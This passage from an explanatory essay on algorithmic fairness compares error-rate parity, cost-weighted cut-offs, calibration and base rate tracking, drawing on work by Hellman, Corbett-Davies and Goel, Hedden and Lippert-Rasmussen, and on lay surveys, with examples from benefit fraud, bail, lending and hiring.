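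Reich's comparison of lowered cut-offs and additional data changed when she let the lender adjust its standards. A lender that has to approve riskier applicants from one group may raise its standards for everyone. In her simulation, the approval rates of reliable payers in the two groups then became equal, rising modestly for the less educated group and falling for the other. Additional data left the more educated group's rate almost unchanged. It raised the less educated group's rate more than lowered cut-offs did, except when the lender considered a bad loan only slightly worse than a missed good one.

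Reich notes that collecting data costs money and may help less when a lender approves most applicants, because more precise scores can push some people below a low cut-off. It can also be intrusive, since less educated applicants in her simulation would have to answer questions about food and family that other applicants would not.

More data about a group can also hurt its members when being flagged brings a penalty. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give an example in which 20% of Black and 20% of white defendants reoffend, and a court detains anyone with a risk of at least 30%. The court uses criminal records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, and detains those at 40%. It ignores white defendants' records and scores them all at 20%, so it detains none of them. This happens even though the scores are calibrated within each group and the cut-off is the same for everyone.

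The effect of better evidence at the benefits office depends on which group it concerns. In the original normal model, raising the frauds' mean in group B from 2 to 2.64 would lower that group's FNR from 73% to 46%, the same as group A's. The FPRs would still be 2.9% in group A and 0.6% in group B, so honest people in group A would gain nothing. To lower group A's FPR to group B's original 0.5% while keeping the 20% cut-off, the office would have to raise the frauds' mean in group A from 2 to about 4.4. It would then miss only 4% of the frauds in group A but still miss 73% of those in group B.

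## Arguments and surveys on which gap to correct

Better evidence takes time to collect, and meanwhile an office has to decide which mistakes matter most. The usual first step is to weight each kind of mistake by how much harm it does.

### The cheapest rule

Suppose that wrongly flagging an honest person costs c_FP and missing a fraud costs c_FN, whichever group the person belongs to. If an applicant's risk of fraud is r, flagging her has an expected cost of (1 − r) × c_FP, and leaving her alone has an expected cost of r × c_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

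r > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%, as in the normal model.

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, gives examples in which the cut-off for a decision depends on how bad each error would be. A doctor recommends rabies treatment for a baby who was probably never bitten, because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75% sure that a man threw a punch should acquit him in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one. In the civil trial, the two errors are about equally bad, so the cut-off is 50%. In the criminal trial, if convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, the cut-off is 10/11, or about 91%.

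*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) derives a general version that also assigns a value to correct decisions, which matters when a flag does harm even if it is correct. In its bail example, detention does the same harm whether or not the defendant would have committed a crime. The cut-off is then the harm of detention divided by the value of preventing a crime. A court that values preventing a crime at twice the harm of detention should detain people with a risk of at least 50%.

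If each type of error does the same harm in both groups, the same cut-off minimizes total harm in both, and the gaps in error rates remain. In the normal model, the 20% cut-off produces 324 false alarms and 256 misses among 20,000 applicants. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 4, the total harm is 1,348. The least harmful rule with equal error rates across the groups has a total of about 1,427, or 6% more.

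The answer changes if a wrongful investigation hurts one group more. For example, if fewer people in group A have savings to live on while the office withholds a payment, the office should require a higher probability of fraud before flagging anyone in that group. The table shows which rule has the lowest total loss at different levels of harm, with all other losses unchanged.

| Harm of a false alarm in A, relative to B | Cut-off in A | FPR, A and B | FNR, A and B |
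|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20% | 2.9% and 0.5% | 46% and 73% |
| 2 times | 33% | 1.2% and 0.5% | 60% and 73% |
| 4.1 times | 51% | 0.5% and 0.5% | 73% and 73% |
| 8 times | 67% | 0.2% and 0.5% | 83% and 73% |

An office that equalises error rates in this model acts as if a false alarm, compared with a miss, were 4.1 times as bad in group A as in group B. That figure is the ratio of the groups' odds of fraud. Anyone who defends equal error rates purely by the harm that errors do would have to show a difference that large. A smaller difference justifies narrowing the gaps but not closing them.

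### Whose costs?

Whoever applies the formula must choose whose losses to count. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, suggest that refusing credit to someone who deserves it can do more than ten times as much social harm as lending to someone who can't repay. Under the cost rule, a lender should then refuse only people who are at least 91% likely to default. Hardt and colleagues' hypothetical lender, which considers only its own profit, refuses anyone whose risk exceeds 18%.

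Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of bias reflect the decision-maker's interests, because they treat bias as a departure from maximum profit. He would instead study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare between and within groups.

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a single cut-off often serves each group's own interests. Most victims of violent crime know the offender, so detaining a dangerous defendant mainly protects the defendant's own community. If 25% is the best cut-off for everyone, equalising false positive rates in their data from Broward County takes cut-offs of 31% and 17%, which are both wrong for the people they apply to. (The paper gives the 17% cut-off to Black defendants, but it also says that white defendants face the overly strict one, so the two figures appear to have changed places.)

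This argument is weaker for benefit fraud. Honest members of group A bear the extra investigations, but the savings go to taxpayers in general.

### When a flag punishes and when it helps

Many offices can't quantify the harm from each type of error. As a rule of thumb, the guidance for the auditing toolkit *Aequitas* suggests comparing false positives across groups when a flag leads to punishment, and false negatives when it leads to help. Bambauer and Zarsky complain in *Fair-Enough AI* that most policy frameworks say little about how to choose between competing versions of fairness, so even a rough rule is useful.

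Under this rule, which group is disadvantaged can depend on what the test is used for, even when the confusion table is the same. In the first benefits office example, group A had the higher false positive rate and group B the higher false negative rate. Honest people in group A are worse off if a flag starts a fraud investigation, but sick people in group B would be worse off if the same table described a screening test for a disease.

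The auditor also has to decide which people she is most concerned about. For punitive flags, the guidance suggests comparing the false positive share if her concern is everyone in a group, the false discovery rate if it is the people flagged, and the false positive rate if it is people who did nothing wrong. Amsterdam chose the false positive share. The British department compares precision, which amounts to comparing false discovery rates.

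When a bank wrongly blocks an account, it punishes an honest customer, so under the rule it should correct the gap in false positive rates. But if fraudsters prefer to impersonate older people, as Jesus and colleagues suggest, the bank should watch both rates, because false positives harm honest older people when they apply for an account and false negatives harm them when somebody else applies in their name.

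A welfare inquiry that brings home visits and demands for bank statements is close to a punishment even if it finds nothing, so false positives matter most. But some inquiries catch honest mistakes before they grow into large debts, and for those claimants a false negative can be worse. The office could send a friendly reminder when it suspects an honest mistake and an investigator when it suspects fraud.

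In medical screening, a flag usually leads to further tests and treatment, so the rule is to correct the gap in false negative rates. False positives also matter if the next step is surgery. Wu and colleagues consider a missed cancer more than ten times as bad as a false alarm because a doctor can order another test, but this ratio depends on how burdensome that test is.

These examples suggest another remedy, which is to change what happens to people who are flagged. Hellman agrees with the legal scholar Sandra Mayson that a higher false positive rate among Black defendants would matter less if a high-risk score led to support instead of jail, but she adds that this is politically difficult. This change may be easier in benefit offices, where staff could often check a document before they stop a payment.

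The rule of thumb doesn't set a limit on how large a gap is acceptable. Wu and colleagues propose minimising the weighted total of errors while keeping differences in false negative rates within a small tolerance. But their example of a 5% limit applies to predicted reoffending rates, which can be equal across groups even when false negative rates differ widely.

### The view from inside and outside

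A strong reason to care about error rates is that they describe how a person's own conduct or ability affects her treatment. Precision, the measure an investigator uses, can give the opposite impression.

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, imagines 500 men and 500 women applying for a position. Because of past discrimination, 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified. The hiring committee ignores gender and correctly judges 90% of qualified and 90% of unqualified applicants. It approves 162 qualified and 32 unqualified men, and 18 qualified and 48 unqualified women. So 84% of approved men are qualified, compared with 27% of approved women.

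Among qualified applicants, women and men have the same chance of approval, and the same is true among unqualified applicants. An observer who looks only at the approved applicants might still conclude that the committee is lenient towards women.

Now suppose the committee becomes much more sceptical of women and approves only 12 of the 20 who are qualified and 24 of the 480 who are not. A third of the approved women are qualified, still far below the share for men. The observer still concludes that the committee is lenient towards women, although it now rejects qualified women four times as often as qualified men.

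### Hellman's error ratio

Hellman argues that precision and calibration mainly concern belief, because they indicate how confident we should be in a score. Fairness usually concerns action, which also depends on how harmful each mistake is. She therefore proposes *error ratio parity*, which requires the same ratio of false positive rate to false negative rate in each group.

Hellman's argument starts with a jury that convicts Black defendants when guilt is more likely than not but convicts white defendants only when guilt is beyond reasonable doubt. Such a jury plainly discriminates. It tolerates more wrongful convictions for each wrongful acquittal when the defendant is Black, so Hellman regards an unequal balance of errors as another way of describing the same wrong.

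She also concedes the main objection, that the balance of errors can differ between groups even if the standard is the same. This is because a confusion table includes people against whom the evidence is far stronger or weaker than the standard requires. In the normal model, for example, the office treats a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm in both groups, but it makes 1.5 false alarms per miss in group A and 0.6 in group B.

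Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as a reason for suspicion. Such ratios give an office a reason to spend money checking its data, especially if the group has suffered discrimination. They may also show that the office is *compounding injustice*, which can happen even with accurate data. If prisoners who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend, for example, a parole board that counts the abuse against them disadvantages them further because of an injustice they already suffered.

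Another legal scholar, Aziz Huq, would count benefits to the whole group. If extra detentions of Black defendants prevent crimes against Black victims, the group could gain overall. Hellman replies with an invented exam. Among both men and women, about 75% of those who get an A are well prepared, but 91% of well-prepared women get an A, compared with only 42% of well-prepared men. Men who never took the exam might benefit because they face less competition for jobs from the men it underrates, but that benefit doesn't make the exam fair to the men who took it.

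The reply succeeds if fairness concerns only how a system treats the people it scores relative to one another. But benefits to others may still matter to whether a court should use the system, and Hellman accepts that they have some moral weight.

### Would she rather belong to the other group?

Long argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. Lippert-Rasmussen sets out the argument as follows:

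- A higher false positive rate in a person's group gives her no reason to wish that she belonged to the other group.
- If an inequality gives nobody such a reason, nobody can complain that it makes the procedure unfair to them.
- If nobody has that complaint, the inequality alone doesn't make the procedure unfair.

COMPAS doesn't ask about race, so a Black defendant who never reoffended would have received the same score if she had been white and everything else about her had stayed the same. The higher false positive rate for Black defendants describes how scores are distributed within that group.

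The first step fails when a score uses group membership. In the normal model, the office flags an honest applicant with evidence of 2.2 only if she belongs to group A, so she has a reason to prefer being in group B. The phrase "everything else" is also hard to apply to COMPAS. If police stop Black people more often, a Black defendant might have had a shorter record had she been white.

Lippert-Rasmussen accepts the argument for the sake of discussion and uses it against calibration. An unqualified man in the hiring example has a 10% chance of being wrongly approved. He would have the same chance if he were a woman, so by Long's reasoning he can't complain about the committee's unequal precision. If the argument shows that fairness doesn't require equal error rates, it also shows that fairness doesn't require calibration by group, at least where unequal prevalence is the only reason for the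 miscalibration.

### Coins and people

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, lists eleven statistical criteria and argues that none of them, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for a fair prediction. He imagines people who each hold a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and an algorithm that reads this chance and predicts heads if it is above 50%.

Suppose every coin has either an 80% or a 20% chance of heads. Room 1 contains 15 people with 80% coins and 5 with 20% coins, and Room 2 contains the reverse. The table gives the expected results.

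| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People whose coins land heads | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 / 7 = 43% | 1 / 13 = 8% |
| False negative rate | 1 / 13 = 8% | 3 / 7 = 43% |

The algorithm uses each coin's exact chance of heads, ignores the rooms and applies one rule to everyone, so it is hard to see whom it treats unfairly. Yet the error gaps are large, and the room with the higher false positive rate has the lower false negative rate. In Hedden's own version, the error rates differ even though heads are equally common in both rooms.

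One reply, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a summary of, is that people are not coins. A coin's chance of heads is a fact about that coin, whereas a fraud score usually comes from the records of other people who resemble the applicant. Someone had to choose which facts make people similar, and those facts may describe one group better than another. An algorithm that reads the true chance from a label avoids these problems.

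The reply limits what the example can prove about real systems, but it doesn't show that fairness strictly requires equal error rates. Even if more accurate facts about each applicant brought a fraud score closer to the coin case, the gaps could remain. Hedden accepts that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness, and he discusses predictions, not the decisions people base on them. An auditor could agree with both sides and still investigate the gap.

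### People far from the cut-off

Economists call the people close to a cut-off *marginal*. Whether an office applies the same standard to two groups depends on how it treats these people. Error rates also include everyone far from the cut-off, so they can change even when the standard stays the same, a problem called *infra-marginality*.

Suppose another 9,600 honest people from group A apply to the original benefits office. Their claims are simple, and the office flags none. The group's false positive rate falls from 12.5% to 6.25%, although the office treats all the earlier applicants as before. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a case in which prosecutors begin charging minor drug offences that mostly involve Black people. If courts release these low-risk defendants, the false positive rate for Black defendants falls because of a charging policy that arguably hurts Black people.

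An auditor can partly solve this by comparing honest people with similar claims. The rate for group A's earlier applicants would still be 12.5%. But as she narrows the comparison, she gets closer to asking whether the office treats people with the same risk alike, which is the question critics of error rates prefer.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also dispute the claim by Hardt and colleagues that parity encourages decision-makers to improve their predictions. Using the Broward County data, they made the scores for Black defendants less accurate by giving groups of low-risk and high-risk people the same average score, which brought more people below a fixed cut-off of 25%. The false positive rates became equal only when the area under the ROC curve for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57. They call the Black defendants whom the court would still detain "simply unlucky", because scores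 that inaccurate are barely better than guessing.

This is a good objection to equalising the false positive rate alone, but not to equalising both error rates, because the degraded score would miss many more Black reoffenders and create a gap in false negative rates.

Precision has the same weakness as the false positive rate. Police researchers often use an *outcome test*, which compares how often searches of each group find something illegal. Suppose officers search every driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying drugs. If the drivers they search in one group all have a 40% chance and those in the other a 15% chance, searches of the second group succeed much less often, even though officers applied the same standard to both. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) presents a test that estimates the standard and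 the distribution of risk together. Applying it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina showed that the simple outcome test can mislead in practice.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that an auditor can observe an algorithm's cut-off directly. But a single cut-off holds groups to the same standard only if the score is right. If the office overestimates fraud in group A, that group still faces a stricter standard.

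### Calibration as a rival standard

If error rates can mislead, fairness may instead require calibration by group. Loi and Heitz (2021), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that it does in some settings but not in others. They treat unfairness as wrongful discrimination, which occurs only when a practice leaves one group worse off and meets certain other conditions.

In the first case, Ann and Bob use film recommendations. A film they like is worth 1, a film they dislike −1, and watching nothing 0. If the chance of liking a film is p, watching it has an expected value of 2p − 1, so they should watch when p is above 0.5. Ann's scores equal her true chances of liking each film. If every chance from 0 to 1 is equally common, she gains 0.25 per recommendation on average.

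Suppose Bob's scores are 0.2 too high, so he watches every film with a true chance above 0.3 and gains only 0.21. If the system makes such mistakes for men but not for women, it leaves men worse off. Equal error rates wouldn't prevent this, because a mistake about a film with a 10% chance does more harm on average than a mistake about one with a 40% chance.

In the second case, a judge uses a label of high or low risk to decide who gets parole. The label has equal error rates for men and women but unequal precision. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm for each prisoner who is denied parole but wouldn't have reoffended. Such prisoners face the same chance of denial in both groups, so Loi and Heitz conclude that neither group is worse off.

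That conclusion depends on averaging harm only over people who wouldn't reoffend. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women would reoffend, and the judge wrongly denies parole to 30% of those who wouldn't in each group. The denials then affect 12% of all men and 18% of all women, so women are worse off by the false positive share. The example still supports the broader claim that the right measure depends on who uses a score and whom its mistakes hurt.

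Lippert-Rasmussen reaches a similar position by comparing hiring with sentencing. He says that these three claims can't all be true:

- Unequal precision doesn't make the gender-blind hiring process unfairly biased.
- Hiring and sentencing don't differ in this respect.
- Unequal precision makes sentencing unfairly biased.

He gives up the third claim for cases where unequal precision merely reflects unequal prevalence. To defend the first claim, he imagines adding five points to every man's application. If fairness required equal precision, men could still complain of bias whenever the bonus was too small to equalise precision, even though the process openly favours them.

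Lippert-Rasmussen also considers whether sentencing differs because it harms people, because the state carries it out or because an algorithm is involved. None of these differences persuades him, though he admits that his case is inconclusive. Another difference still matters for policy, because unequal standards in sentencing can expose other people to crime. He does not go as far as saying that courts should equalise error rates all things considered.

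Calibration can also hide discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood. Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default equally often, so the score is calibrated by race. If most Black applicants live in neighbourhoods with high default rates, the bank can reject nearly all of them, including those whose income and credit history show that they would repay. The score is calibrated even though it ignores that information.

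### Average scores that track prevalence

In place of calibration, Stewart and colleagues used a weaker condition, the philosopher Benjamin Eva's *base rate tracking*. It requires groups' average scores to differ only as much as their prevalence does.

With fraud rates of 4% and 1%, average scores of 4% and 1% pass, as do averages of 6% and 3%. Eva also mentions a version based on ratios, which averages of 6% and 3% fail because the first is 1.5 times its group's fraud rate and the second is 3 times. Averages of 8% and 2% pass the ratio version but fail the original. An office that overstates everyone's risk therefore needs a reason for choosing one version over the other.

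Either version can detect a score that exaggerates the difference between groups, but neither tests whether the score is accurate for individuals, so base rate tracking is at best one check among several. For example, an office could give a score of 1 to 400 honest people in group A and 100 honest people in group B, and 0 to everyone else. The average scores would be 4% and 1%, but every person with a high score would be innocent.

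### Group prevalence as evidence about a person

Error gaps in the normal model arise because the office counts an applicant's group as evidence. If the fraud rates are right, this is rational in the sense that it lowers the expected loss from mistakes. But an honest applicant in group A can't change her group's fraud rate, and she is investigated on evidence that wouldn't lead to an investigation in group B. She can reasonably call that unfair even if she accepts all the office's probabilities.

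Hellman distinguishes believing something from acting on it. The office might be right about the applicant's risk and still have a moral reason not to act on the part of it that comes from her group. Some philosophers Hellman cites go further and hold that moral stakes affect what a person ought to believe. On their view, a caseworker may need stronger evidence before concluding that someone is a fraudster if a false conclusion would wrong that person, even though the fraud rate in each group is unchanged.

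Ignoring group membership can be unfair too. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that among people in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7, less than 50% of women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5. A court that ignored sex would detain some women while releasing men who posed a greater risk. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women, and its supreme court has accepted the practice because it makes predictions more accurate.

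The quality of the prevalence figures also matters. In the 1970s, Oklahoma let women buy low-alcohol beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, and defended the law with figures on drunk driving. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Craig v. Boren*. Justice Brennan noted that police might arrest reckless young men while young women were "chivalrously escorted home", so arrests could overstate the difference in drunk driving between the sexes.

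Using group membership to interpret other facts about a person is also different from counting it against them. Hellman gives the example that unstable housing might predict reoffending for white defendants but not for Black defendants. A model given each defendant's race could then ignore housing for Black defendants. She argues that American law probably allows some uses of race like this, though not a separate cut-off for each race. Using group membership this way is easier to defend than adding suspicion because of a group's fraud rate, since it makes the evidence about each person more accurate. But it can't close gaps that come only from prevalence, because the evidence then already means the same in both groups.

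An office can often avoid relying on group prevalence by asking for more information. If a payslip would settle the question for applicants with evidence between 1.90 and 2.60, the office can request one from everyone in that range, which takes little effort and treats the groups alike. The case for using group prevalence is strongest when a decision is urgent and no such check is available.

### What people prefer in surveys

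Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, showed online workers pairs of algorithms and asked which was more discriminatory. One scenario concerned predictions of reoffending and the other skin cancer. The researchers chose each new pair based on the participant's earlier answers, to find the definition of fairness that best matched those answers. Equal flag rates, also called demographic parity, matched best in both scenarios, even when the researchers explained the alternatives.

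That preference is hard to follow when prevalence differs, because even a perfect classifier would have to make mistakes to flag the groups at equal rates. The participants may have wanted this, or they may have found equal flag rates the easiest pattern to see.

Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models*, asked 502 online workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk to each compare two models for granting bail. One model equalised one property across racial groups and let a second vary, and the other model did the reverse. The four properties studied were accuracy, the false positive rate, outcomes and whether the model considered race.

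Participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, but a substantial minority strongly preferred the less popular side of every trade-off. Even when most participants considered a model fair and unbiased, they didn't agree that it was better than a human judge.

Neither experiment had people choose directly between closing a gap in false positive rates and closing one in false negative rates. The bail result fits the Aequitas guidance, because a false positive in a bail decision keeps someone in jail. But participants were choosing between false positive rates and accuracy, so we can't infer how many extra false negatives they would have accepted.

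In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020), Saha, Schumann and colleagues tested whether people could apply fairness rules explained to them in an online survey. Those who understood a rule better tended to like it less. A survey that reports only preferences may therefore be measuring reactions to a rule that many participants have misunderstood.

A more recent study, *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, ran two experiments with 1,193 people on hiring and criminal justice. Participants of all political leanings approved of algorithms that made decisions independently of group and condemned those that favoured privileged groups. Liberals and members of racial minorities rated algorithms that favoured marginalised groups about as highly as neutral ones, while conservatives and members of the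 dominant racial group rated them about as badly as discriminatory ones. Part of the disagreement was about which groups, if any, were marginalised. An office that uses separate cut-offs to close an error gap could face the same division, especially if it describes the cut-offs as help for one group.

A public office can legitimately consider people's preferences when weighing false alarms against misses, since taxpayers and claimants bear the consequences. Knowing those preferences can also help the office anticipate that people will reject or misunderstand a rule. But preferences aren't evidence that recorded fraud rates are accurate, and they can't make two incompatible criteria compatible. A majority's preference also doesn't resolve the complaint of an honest person whom the office keeps investigating. Online workers comparing hypothetical bail models may never face such a decision themselves,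 so an office should also ask the people it flags and those it misses.
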